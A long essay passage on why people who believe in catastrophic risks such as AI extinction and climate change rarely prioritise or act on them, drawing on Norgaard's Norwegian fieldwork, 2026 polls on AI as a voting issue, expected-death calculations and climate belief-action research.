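Norgaard's own research suggests that a whole community can avoid a subject together. From June 2000 she spent a year in Bygdaby, her name for a rural community of about 14,000 people in western Norway, studying how residents dealt with climate change. She chose Norway because its people are well educated, prosperous, politically active and among the world's keenest newspaper readers. If they failed to respond, it would be hard to blame ignorance, poverty or political apathy.

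The winter was unusually warm. Snow came about two months late, and the ski area opened on December 26 with a single run of artificial snow that crews had worked around the clock for two weeks to make. Norway's three largest newspapers ran 34 stories on climate change between November and January. Residents often remarked on the strange weather, and many linked it to climate change.

Norgaard reports in *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006) that global warming didn't come up in the local newspaper or in the strategy meetings she attended of local political, volunteer and environmental groups. She also listened to everyday conversation, noting what people left out as well as what they discussed, and interviewed 46 people for one to two hours each. She first asked them about the biggest challenges facing the community, the country and the world. Often they didn't mention global warming, so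 she asked about the weather, then whether they believed in climate change and talked about it with friends.

Norgaard calls what she saw "socially organized denial". Hardly anyone rejected the science, but people failed to connect it to their lives, which the sociologist Stanley Cohen calls implicatory denial. They did this by following shared rules about what to notice, feel and say. One rule was to keep to local matters. Another was to look to the past, so it was more normal to discuss what had happened in Bygdaby 200 years earlier than what might happen there in 20 years. People were also supposed to stay optimistic, seem in control and be "cool", which left little room for fear or guilt. If the subject came up anyway, they had stock replies, such as that Norway is a small country or that America is worse.

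Some residents described avoidance directly. One held his hands in front of his eyes as he said, "people want to protect themselves a bit." A teacher said, "We live in one way and we think in another." In her other 2006 article on the town, *People want to protect themselves a little bit*, Norgaard writes that thinking about climate change made people feel helpless and guilty, and threatened their sense of who they were.

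Norgaard acknowledges that she can't prove denial caused the inaction. A rule about sticking to local matters would keep most of the world's troubles out of conversation, whether or not anyone was afraid of them. She also saw people use the same strategies with global poverty and human rights. The share of Norwegians who told national surveys they were very worried about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to less than 10% by 2001. Norgaard treats the decline as part of the puzzle, but it could also mean that many people in Bygdaby had little fear to manage. And one resident guessed that others were thinking, "I can't do anything about it anyway", which would explain inaction without denial.

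Norgaard argues that silence about climate change protected Norwegians' comfortable relationship with the oil that made them rich. If so, people in an equally well-informed country without oil should have talked about climate change more freely. Studying a second town in such a country would have helped test this.

In *Implicatory denial*, Norgaard (2017) argues that the remedy is conversation, and that people need to be able to talk about the danger and their feelings about it without breaking a social rule. If she is right, silence can sustain itself, because each person takes everyone else's calm as a sign that there is nothing to discuss.

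### Do people avoid the subject of AI?

Many people who worry about AI describe something similar. The campaign group PauseAI writes in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that the subject is hard to bring up, and that most people respond at first with ridicule, denial and disbelief. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, attributes to six speakers the view that complacency and denial are delaying AI safety. These are worried people's impressions of everyone else, so Fiske's warning about false consensus applies. PauseAI also observes that people often become afraid only after thinking about the risk for a long time. Someone who laughs at the idea on first hearing it may therefore not be suppressing any fear.

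Fieldwork like Norgaard's would help here, but nobody appears to have published any on AI workers or on how people in an ordinary town talk about AI. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes a company employee who plays down the danger because the public relations department would object to anything else, and a scientist who copes with all stress by denying its cause. Both characters are illustrations, and only the scientist is avoiding the thought. The employee may think about the danger constantly and keep quiet to protect his job.

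Hundreds of people in the AI industry signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the industry has not been silent about the risk. It resembles Norway more closely in how people justify carrying on. The Norwegian government argued that producing more oil and gas would help the climate, because Norwegian fuel was cleaner than what other countries would sell instead. Norgaard calls such an argument a "claim to virtue", a term borrowed from Lifton. Anthropic argues in the same way that it should build dangerous AI because less careful companies would otherwise lead. The similarity doesn't make Anthropic's argument denial, because an argument can be convenient for the person making it and still be correct.

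No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have offered people information about AI catastrophe and counted how many refused it, and the nearest research leaves the question open. Zhou (2026), in *Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era*, proposes that people with more existential anxiety about AI rely more on defenses such as repression and denial, but the abstract of this conference poster gives only the hypothesis. According to the University of Zurich, people who saw apocalyptic warnings about AI in an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) remained alert to AI's present harms, so the warnings didn't make them shut out the whole subject. But the researchers showed them the warnings, and avoidance mostly happens earlier, when people decide whether to look.

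*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes the most explicit case that people avoid the subject. The paper argues from general psychology that people react badly to talk of extinction because they avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with anything that lacks a personal reference point. Only the first of these is a motive for avoiding the subject. The other two could leave people unmoved even when they are willing to think about it.

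Field surveyed AI experts on whether "we can always just turn off the AI." Among those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 41% agreed, compared with 15% of those who knew the term. Perhaps some experts avoid safety research because it would disturb a comforting belief, but it is at least as likely that they never had a reason to read it.

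In a 2026 survey by the American Press Institute, about half of American teenagers and adults said they actively tried to avoid news, and roughly three in five avoided news about national politics. About a third found the news overwhelming or too stressful. People may avoid news about AI too, but the institute's summary gives no figure for it. Respondents avoided celebrity news the most, which suggests that people often avoid a subject out of boredom or irritation rather than dread.

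People do not seem to avoid pollsters' questions about extinction. When Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival, about 98% chose one of the four answers. This rules out only the strongest kind of avoidance, because a person can answer in a few seconds and then think about something else.

### How could researchers tell?

Avoidance is an appealing explanation partly because it can fit whatever people do. Someone who talks about AI risk can be called facing it, while someone who stays silent or says she isn't afraid can be called in denial. An explanation that fits every possible behavior doesn't help us work out why people behave as they do, so anyone who favors it should specify what results would prove it wrong.

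A pollster could get such results at the end of an ordinary survey. Everyone would choose between two short articles of the same length, so nobody could save time by refusing one. Half of the sample would choose between an article on experts' latest estimates of the chance of extinction and a dull one about, say, the history of zip codes. The other half would choose between the same dull article and one about AI in farming. If, with 1,000 people in each half, 35% turned down the extinction article and 20% the farming one, the difference would be too large to be due to chance, and something about extinction must have put people off.

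People who skip an article about extinction might find it boring or think they already know what it says. The pollster could check by offering some of them a dollar to read it. Someone who merely finds the article useless should take the money, so anyone who refuses is giving up a dollar to avoid knowing. Offering more money would show how strong the reluctance is.

Some people could also be told beforehand that the article ends with something effective they can do. Those who avoid the subject because they feel helpless should refuse this version less often. This comparison alone would prove little, because anyone might prefer a more useful article, but combined with the payments it could distinguish dread from lack of interest. Existing research gives some reason to expect an effect. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* cites studies in which anxiety about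 AI discouraged people from learning, and others in which it accompanied greater motivation among people who felt able to cope. Those studies concerned worries such as jobs and privacy rather than extinction.

Voters who say extinction is likely but rank another issue higher would be the most informative to study. If avoidance explains their choice, they should refuse the extinction article more often than the farming one, and some should give up money to avoid reading it. Avoidance doesn't explain their choice if they read it as readily as anything else and still leave AI out of their top two issues.

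## Can people believe in the risk and reasonably rank it low?

Someone can believe that AI may end humanity and still have good reasons to make no sacrifices to prevent it and to vote on other issues. One person can barely change the risk, most people don't know of anything useful to do, and they have to pay rent whatever happens with AI. These reasons are much weaker for a voter who calls extinction likely but doesn't name AI when a pollster asks what matters most, because naming it takes no sacrifice.

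### How much can one person change?

Suppose a worried woman gives $6,000, a tenth of her income, to groups working on AI safety. Suppose also, generously, that an extra $10 billion would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, and that every dollar helps equally. Her gift then lowers the chance by

0.01 × $6,000 / $10 billion = 6 in a billion.

American regulators value a prevented death at over $10 million, which makes a one-in-a-million cut in a person's risk of dying worth about $10 to her. On that scale, she has paid $6,000 for six cents' worth of safety. She would also get the same protection from other people's gifts if she gave nothing. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions this free-rider problem as one proposed reason why societies spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

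A law avoids the problem because it binds everyone at once. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking AI's risks too lightly, and wanted new regulations. A voter can want regulations without making a private sacrifice, just as she can favor higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra.

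Most people would also struggle to find something useful to do. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 83% of Americans said they were hearing news about AI, but 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 83% were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People who don't know who runs the companies probably don't know which bill or charity would make AI safer either.

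Believing in the danger doesn't oblige anyone to worry about it either. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that, among 2,407 US adults surveyed, about 59% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet the researchers estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI's effects a little at most in daily life. People may be able to worry about only so much, and worry that leads to no action doesn't help anyone.

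However, having little influence doesn't explain why someone votes on prices instead of AI, because her ballot is just as unlikely to decide who sets economic policy.

### When the parties look the same

How strongly an issue pulls a voter toward one party depends on two things, which multiply:

pull = importance of the issue × difference she sees between the parties on it

If she gives AI an importance of 10 but sees no difference between the candidates on it, AI won't affect her vote. She will vote based on grocery prices instead, even if she gives them an importance of 3 and sees only a small difference.

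Many voters seem to be in this position. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters that NBC News (2026) ran from February 27 to March 3, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the reverse. When the pollsters asked which party would deal better with AI, 19% chose the Democrats and 20% the Republicans. Another 24% said the parties were about the same, 33% said neither would do a good job, and 4% weren't sure.

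The parties also tied on the economy in that survey, at 40% each. But four in five voters preferred one party or the other, so the issue could still decide their votes. On AI, about three in five had no preference.

Other polls found far fewer voters without a preference. In April, Fox News (2026) found that 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought Republicans would. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll released in mid-September put Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats ahead by 13 points.

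| Poll, 2026 | Democrats better on AI | Republicans better on AI | Chose neither party |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| Navigator Research, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Much of the variation in the last column must come from how the pollsters asked. NBC offered people the options of saying that both parties were about the same or that neither was good, and most chose one of these. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Almost everyone in the Fox poll picked a party, which suggests that Fox gave them little chance to answer otherwise.

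When a pollster asks people to pick the better party on AI, those who have no view probably name the party they usually support. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters under 30, while Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Some of those voters may have compared the parties' plans, but that would have been hard. Rothschild describes a president who wanted to build AI as fast as possible, other Republicans with more nuanced views, and Democrats who called the issue urgent but didn't agree on what to do.

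Comparing issues within a single poll avoids most of the problems with wording, and in both polls more people named neither party on AI than on the economy or immigration. Of the seven issues in the Quinnipiac poll, AI had the largest share who named neither party, at 29%, compared with 10% for the economy and 9% for immigration. Navigator Research found 44% for AI, 26% for jobs and the economy, and 20% for immigration. The parties' apparent similarity on AI is therefore one reason the issue decides few votes, though by the fall that reason no longer applied to everyone.

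Fewer people may have good reason to rank the risk low in future. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in September, compared with 29% of Republicans. Parties tend to follow their supporters. According to Quinnipiac's headline, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. That preference can affect a race only if the candidates disagree about guardrails and voters know it. Even then, a voter may prefer one candidate on AI but choose the other because of health care.

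### Is extinction worse than other disasters?

People might also rank AI low because they see extinction as one terrible disaster among several. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

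Parfit thought the step from near-extinction to extinction mattered more than the step from peace to near-extinction, because survivors could rebuild. He expected most people to disagree, and only 23% of the British participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst shared his view.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived.

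| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of those giving the expected ranking who thought the step to extinction was the greater difference.*

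The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 students. The American result for sterility could be due to chance, but the rest of the pattern held up. People seem to concentrate on the immediate deaths, and by that measure losing the first 80% of people is worse than losing the last 20%. Many change their minds when reminded of the future that extinction would destroy.

A fourth sample was 71 people from the effective altruism movement who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who saw the original version and gave the expected ranking, 86% thought the step to extinction was greater. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for working on the problem. People may also learn it afterwards, since Parfit's argument is well known in the movement.

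These results help explain why the public doesn't put extinction in a class of its own, above pandemics or nuclear war. But they do little to explain why AI ranks below the cost of living, because someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than the deaths of 6.4 billion people still thinks it is far worse than inflation.

The same researchers directly asked 183 Americans how important it was to fund work that makes human extinction less likely, compared with funding other public services such as schools, hospitals and pensions. On a scale from 1 (much less important) to 7 (much more important), the average was 5.43, above the midpoint of 4. Participants also felt strongly that extinction needed to be prevented, with an average of 6.01. The sample was small, and a questionnaire about human extinction is bound to put the subject in people's minds. Still, the answers don't suggest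 that participants had considered extinction and decided that schools matter more.

### What 400 million expected deaths would demand

The main argument against ranking the risk low is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of extinction times the number of people who would die. A 5% chance among 8 billion people is an expected 400 million deaths. Spread evenly until 2100, that is more than 5 million a year, or almost a tenth of all deaths worldwide. Philosophers who also count future generations get much larger numbers. Nick Bostrom estimates that humanity could have at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and 5% of that is 500 trillion.

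For governments, the argument is strong even without counting future generations. Among 340 million Americans, a 5% chance is 17 million expected deaths. A program that cut that chance by a thousandth, to 4.995%, would prevent 17,000 of them. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, that would justify spending $170 billion. Discounting deaths that are decades away would lower the figure, and a program that slowed AI would also have to make up for the benefits it delayed.

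The calculation could fail if the probability estimate is unreliable or if no program would reduce the risk. Estimates depend so heavily on wording that college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another. The first implies 160 million expected deaths worldwide and the second fewer than 300. Even if the expected loss is huge, a government has no reason to fund a measure that doesn't reduce the risk, although it has an excellent reason to fund research into what would.

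How much reason a person who believes in the risk has to act on it depends on how much she cares about strangers. The $6,000 gift that bought its donor six cents' worth of safety would, on the same generous assumptions, prevent 48 expected deaths worldwide. Someone who valued other people's lives as highly as her own would give the money at once, but hardly anyone lives that way. Few people give a tenth of their income to prevent deaths from malaria, and nobody concludes that the rest doubt malaria exists. Philosophers disagree about whether people ought to give so much. If they ought to, those who don't are being ungenerous, which is no special evidence of what they believe about AI.

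A vote is different, because it costs a person so little. Suppose her ballot has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding which party governs, and the party with the better AI policy would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%. If she knows which party that is, her vote prevents an expected

8 billion × 0.001 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.8 deaths.

If she is only 60% sure, she has to subtract the harm she would do by being wrong, and the figure falls to 0.16. If she has no idea, it is zero. Her ignorance of the parties' positions is therefore a much better excuse than her small influence. It is still only a partial excuse, because an evening's reading that took her from no idea to 60% sure would be well worth doing. But someone who votes mainly with her own household in mind can still sensibly choose based on the cost of living.

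### Naming AI costs nothing

Limited influence and limited generosity can explain most of why people who believe in the risk don't sign petitions, donate much or change careers. A 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe also barely changes how much a person should save. The similarity between the parties explains some of why people don't vote on the risk. But none of this explains why about nine in ten of the voters who called extinction likely in The Argument's poll left AI out of their top two issues. Naming an issue didn't require them to pay anything, trust a party or believe that they could make a difference. If "likely" means a chance of at least 50%, the risk they described has an expected loss of at least 4 billion lives.

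Some of them may still have been consistent. In the study of 183 Americans, 22% did not call human extinction bad when they had to choose between "bad" and "not bad". Others may count only problems that a government can fix as "issues", and think this one is hopeless. How soon people expect extinction could matter too. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which most of the people who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. But those surveys date from 2006 and 2009, and a voter in 2026 who sees AI as the cause probably expects extinction sooner.

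The label may explain more of the low ranking. Puck's list offered voters "artificial intelligence", which could suggest chatbots, homework and layoffs as easily as human extinction. A pollster could give half of a sample that list and the other half one that said "preventing AI from ending humanity". If the second version drew 20% and the first 4%, that would show that many voters who leave AI out care about extinction but don't connect it with the term on the list. If both drew 4%, voters who say extinction is likely would have passed over it even when the list named it, and a reasonable person who believed her own answer would find that hard to defend.

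<!-- Note for the editor: this section leaves out the study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues that the remit asks for. The researcher's tool barred the paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, and the researcher left its use for you to decide. If you clear it, it belongs under "Is extinction worse than other disasters?" -->

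## What does climate change show about concern without action?

Two thirds of Americans worry about climate change, yet about 1% name it as the country's biggest problem. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 44% of adults worried about global warming a great deal and another 22% a fair amount. But when Gallup asked people to name the most important problem in their own words, the environment, pollution and climate change together drew 1% in every month from April to September. Allowing for rounding, at most about one in 30 of those who worried a great deal named the subject.

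The technology category scored no higher over the same months. Researchers have studied climate concern for decades, unlike concern about AI, and have often measured in the same study what people believe, how they rank the issue and what they do about it.

### Believing in climate change and ranking it low

*Public opinion on climate change* (Crawley, Coffé and Chapman, 2019) reports an August 2018 survey of 787 people in the United Kingdom. The survey was advertised as about "important political issues", so that nobody would arrive with climate in mind, and asked people to rank eight issues by their importance to the country. The paper then uses latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar answers.

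| Group | Share | Belief that climate change is happening (1 to 7) | Average rank among eight issues | Willingness to pay higher taxes for it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 17% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Moderately engaged | 29% | 6.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Action-wary | 33% | 6.5 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Uncertain | 15% | 5.3 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Deniers | 6% | 2.8 | 7.2 | 1.1 |

The first three groups, 79% of the sample, firmly believed that climate change was happening, but only about a fifth of them were in the highly engaged group. The moderately engaged ranked climate change below 4.5, the average rank under random ordering, and the action-wary ranked it next to last.

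The highly engaged and the action-wary differ little in whether they believe in climate change, but they differ widely on whether it is already harming people. Members of the highly engaged group had a 79% chance of saying it was, compared with 24% for the action-wary. This fits the explanation that people hold the belief but see little reason to act on it yet. It doesn't prove that explanation, because people who care about climate for other reasons may also notice its harms more. The sample also leaned young and left-wing, and some of the statistical tests favored three or four groups over five.

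The gap was wider for AI in The Argument's poll, where roughly 7% of the voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two issues. But it's harder for an issue to reach the top two of a long list than the top three or four of eight.

### Do believers behave differently?

Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth (2018) followed 600 American adults for a year and found that the people most concerned about climate change reported the fewest green actions. Pacific Standard's *On Climate Change, a Disconnect Between Attitudes and Behavior* puts the number of participants at more than 400 and reports that they answered questions seven times, about once every eight weeks. They were asked how often they recycled, took public transportation, bought "green" products and used reusable shopping bags. Skeptics reported doing all of these except recycling more often than the "cautiously worried" or the "highly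 concerned".

The magazine suggests that worried people may feel that one good deed, such as a pledge to Greenpeace, excuses using a plastic bag. Skeptics, who are often conservative, may take pride in doing their part without the government telling them to. But people also take the bus because they have no car and bring a bag because the shop charges for one, so these habits may depend more on income and neighborhood than on views about climate change.

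The highly concerned also supported government climate policy most strongly. Someone who thinks only governments can solve the problem is being consistent if she supports a gasoline tax but forgets to bring reusable bags to the store.

A better test uses an action people have little reason to take except to help the environment. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) analyzes such a test in 60 countries. Participants could work through up to eight pages of numbers, picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The work was tedious and optional, but each completed page paid for a real tree.

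Among about 4,300 people who had seen no climate message beforehand, those to the left of their country's political median scored 80.7 out of 100 on belief in climate change, and those to the right scored 74.2. The two groups planted nearly the same number of trees, averaging 5.02 on the left and 5.09 on the right. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues conclude that conservatives were acting without believing, and that liberals were not failing to act on their beliefs.

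That description is fair, but the two halves differed too little in belief for the test to show much about the effect of belief itself. If belief and tree planting had a correlation of 0.2, a 6.5-point gap in belief would produce a difference of about 0.2 trees, which chance could easily hide in a sample of this size.

Changing people's beliefs about climate change had little effect on what they did. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, people wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. Some of the interventions raised belief slightly, but none led people to plant more trees overall.

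The wider literature finds a weak connection between belief and behavior. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, which combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 nations, found only a small relationship between believing in climate change and being willing to act on it. Kácha, Vintr and Brick (2022), in *Four Europes*, found that beliefs and attitudes predicted behavior and policy preferences across 23 European countries. These findings can both be right, since even a weak relationship helps to predict what large groups will do. People sometimes conclude from the study by Hall and his colleagues that belief makes no difference, but that goes too far.

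### Cheap and costly actions

The relationship may be weak on average because people's concern for the environment affects what they do mainly when acting on it takes little money or trouble. Diekmann and Preisendörfer (2003), in *Green and Greenback*, tested this "low-cost hypothesis" on a random sample of 2,307 Germans, and the results supported it.

In a later experiment described by Linnaeus University, Mike Farjam, Olexandr Nikolaychuk and Giangiacomo Bravo gave Americans real money that they could keep or invest in preventing carbon emissions, at a substantial risk of losing it. Participants generally invested the money when the stakes were low and kept it when the stakes were high.

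Other research has found the opposite. When a town starts collecting recycling from people's doorsteps, for example, concern can become less important, because even people who don't care about the environment put out the box. Keuschnigg and Kratz (2018), in *Thou Shalt Recycle*, tried to reconcile the results by studying 754 people in Munich, where residents carry glass and plastics to neighborhood containers. Some live much closer to a container than others, and few choose their home for that reason, so the distance works somewhat like a random assignment of effort. The model was

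log-odds(recycles) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*A* + *b*₃(*C* × *A*),

where *C* is the effort and *A* is the person's environmental concern. If the low-cost hypothesis is right, *b*₃ is negative, because concern matters less as the walk gets longer.

Keuschnigg and Kratz expected that as the recycling container got farther away, concern would matter less for recycling plastics (a negative *b*₃) and more for recycling glass (a positive *b*₃). Only about half of the respondents fully recycled plastics, while about 80% recycled glass, and neighbors disapproved of people who threw glass in the trash. Keuschnigg and Kratz reasoned that almost everyone recycles glass when the container is close, to avoid disapproval, but only concerned people keep doing it when the container is far away. The results suggested that the low-cost hypothesis holds only where social expectations are weak.

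Neighbors don't expect one another to act on the risk of extinction from AI, so the low-cost hypothesis should apply. It predicts that people worried about AI will sign petitions more often than other people do, but will choose jobs and houses much as everyone else does. It doesn't predict how many will sign, so the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which 3% signed, would be evidence for or against the hypothesis only if someone compared the worried participants with the rest.

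*The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology* (2022) argues that a gap between belief and action is to be expected and isn't a sign of irrationality. Some of it comes from poor measurement, some from people not knowing which actions matter, and some from circumstances, such as living in a town without buses. All three causes apply to AI, but knowing which actions matter is harder there, because someone worried about the climate can at least look up the emissions from a flight.

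### Do people know how many others care?

For the largest survey on willingness to act on climate change, *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They estimate that 69% of the world's population would give 1% of their income to fight global warming and that 89% want more political action.

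The same people guessed what percentage of others in their country would say yes to giving 1%. The average guess was 43%, and people guessed too low in every country, according to Our World in Data.

Such a mistake could stop people from acting, because many will contribute to a common cause only if they think others will too. Suppose everyone willing to pay would do so only if at least half the country joined in. If 69% are willing but everyone believes the figure is 43%, nobody pays. The silence Norgaard observed in Norway could keep people from correcting such a mistake.

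However, the guess of 43% may be more accurate than it looks. People may have been predicting how many of their neighbors would really pay, while 69% is only the share who told an interviewer they would. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that researchers have found that stated willingness to pay does correlate with actual donations. That means people who say yes tend to give more than people who say no, but it doesn't mean that 69% would give 1% of their income.

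Telling people about others' efforts doesn't reliably help either. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (2026) examined three of the messages from the tree-planting experiment. Reading that concern was growing in their country raised participants' support for climate policies. But those who read that a majority were already reducing their emissions, along with an invitation to join in, planted fewer trees than those who read no message. Perhaps they concluded that others were already dealing with the problem.

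Pollsters could ask Americans what share of voters they think is worried about AI and human survival. If people guessed 30% when the true figure was 73%, publishing the true figure might make the subject easier to raise, but the climate experiments give little reason to expect it to change what people do.

### The finite pool of worry

People may also neglect one danger because they are already worried about another. The psychologist Elke Weber helped develop this idea, known as the finite pool of worry. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, by Weber and colleagues, defines it as the idea that people have limited emotional resources, so when they become more worried about one threat they become less worried about others. The paper notes that there had been no conclusive evidence for the idea, and distinguishes it from a finite pool of attention, in which a new threat draws people's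 attention away from an old one.

The years after the 2008 financial crisis seem at first to support the idea. In February 2009, 86% of the people Gallup interviewed said the country's most important problem was economic. The share very worried about global warming was mostly in the low to mid 30s, in percent, from 2009 to 2016, but fell to 25% in 2011.

But the timing fits this explanation poorly. Worry about the climate reached its low two years after economic concern peaked, and stayed well below its present level long after the recession had ended. Belief in the science also weakened. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought human activity was the main cause of warming reached a low of 50% in 2010 and has been at least 60% since 2016. Worrying about her job may distract a person from the climate, but it gives her no reason to change her mind about what causes warming. Something else probably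 contributed, such as politicians and commentators casting doubt on the science.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a cleaner test, since it had nothing to do with climate policy and arrived within weeks. Early research in the United States and the United Kingdom suggested that it was displacing worry about the climate, but The Psychologist notes that those studies were small. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that their concern about the climate had diminished. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the mix of respondents could not have hidden a fall.

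Limited attention is harder to dismiss as an explanation, and it would be enough to explain the polls. People can worry about ten things at once but give Gallup only one or two answers, so a pandemic or rising prices can replace climate or AI in those answers without making anyone less worried about either.

AI wouldn't necessarily move up the list of problems people name if prices stopped rising. The share naming an economic problem fell from 86% in February 2009 to 31% in September 2026, but the share naming climate is still 1%. People named the government, immigration and many other problems instead.

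### How far does AI resemble climate change?

Climate scientists agree about the danger far more than AI researchers do; no comparable majority of AI researchers expects a catastrophe, and the typical one puts the chance at 5% or 10%. Yet near-unanimity among climate scientists hasn't prevented Americans from dividing by party over the cause of warming, which is discouraging for the many campaigners who hope a firmer consensus on AI would win the public over. In the tree-planting experiment, a message that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the Earth is warming, mainly because of human activity, led liberals to plant more trees but had no detectable effect on conservatives.

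Climate change also causes damage that people can see, whereas an AI catastrophe would have no partial version that everyone recognizes. In Change Research's *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (2026), two thirds of 1,541 registered voters said they had experienced at least one extreme weather event in the past year. Such experience seems to have some effect on concern. Gallup found that the share of Americans very worried about warming rose by at least five percentage points from the year before in each of the three years when most reported an unusually warm winter.

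Even so, people interpret the damage through their politics. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic say climate change is harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit. Only about a fifth of Republicans and people who lean Republican agree, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). A serious AI accident might not settle the argument either, since people could blame it on a careless company, a foreign enemy or the other party.

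The parties are much less divided over AI than over climate change. In the Pew survey of 3,524 adults that Insurance Journal describes, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more climate policy, and the gap on that question has been at least 51 points for a decade. YouGov found a gap of 24 points on whether AI's risks are very serious. The parties were once about that close on climate change. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity for warming, and that 20-point gap has since grown to 62 points. The questions differ, but opinion on AI could plausibly divide in the same way.

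A wider gap between the parties on AI would give voters who care about the issue a reason to prefer one party, which most of them now lack. But it would also make laws harder to pass and easier to repeal, as has happened with climate policy under successive presidents.

Of the lessons from climate change, those about personal behavior apply least well to AI. A person can cut her own emissions, starting with a reusable shopping bag and working up to giving up her car, and each ton she avoids reduces warming by a tiny but proportionate amount. Someone worried about AI has few options between canceling a chatbot subscription and changing careers. Flying every month is therefore at least a little evidence of the priorities of someone who fears climate change, and it is stronger evidence than private inaction by someone who fears AI.

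Climate change and the risk from AI both come from industries with a lot to lose from binding regulation. Some fossil fuel companies spent years casting doubt on climate science. The heads of several leading AI companies have instead signed a statement that their technology might cause human extinction, and have kept building it. Their warning should be more believable because they have a financial reason to play the danger down, but some listeners take it as a boast about how powerful the products are.

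People may also have less time to act on AI than on climate change. Nearly half of Americans expect to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetimes, according to YouGov (2026), but the damage builds up gradually. Putting the issue off until the next election does harm, but cutting emissions late is still better than never cutting them. If AI systems escaped human control, there might be no later election at which to correct the mistake. Campaigners who take comfort from the slow growth of climate concern are assuming that they will have as much time to act on AI.

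### When climate did win votes

Climate change has sometimes decided how people vote. In the European Parliament election of May 2019, the German Greens nearly doubled their share, from 10.7% five years earlier to 20.5%, and came second. German voters named climate and the environment more often than any other issue as important to their choice.

Belief had probably changed less than votes had. In August 2018, at the end of Britain's hottest summer on record, the survey by Crawley and colleagues found that Britons believed strongly in climate change but ranked it low among issues. That same month Greta Thunberg, then 15, began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament. In October a United Nations panel reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030, which gave campaigners a deadline. By March 2019, more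 than a million schoolchildren were striking. Their protests kept climate change in the news for months and showed worried adults how many other people were worried. Since all of this happened within a year, nobody can say how much each event contributed to the change in votes.

German voters worried about the climate also had a party to vote for. The Greens had campaigned on the environment for four decades, and under proportional representation a vote for them was not wasted. Less was also at stake in 2019, because a European election doesn't choose the national government. In the next federal election, in September 2021, the Greens won 14.8%, well above their 8.9% in 2017 but below their 2019 European result. The low-cost hypothesis would predict that drop, though the pandemic and a poor campaign may also explain it.

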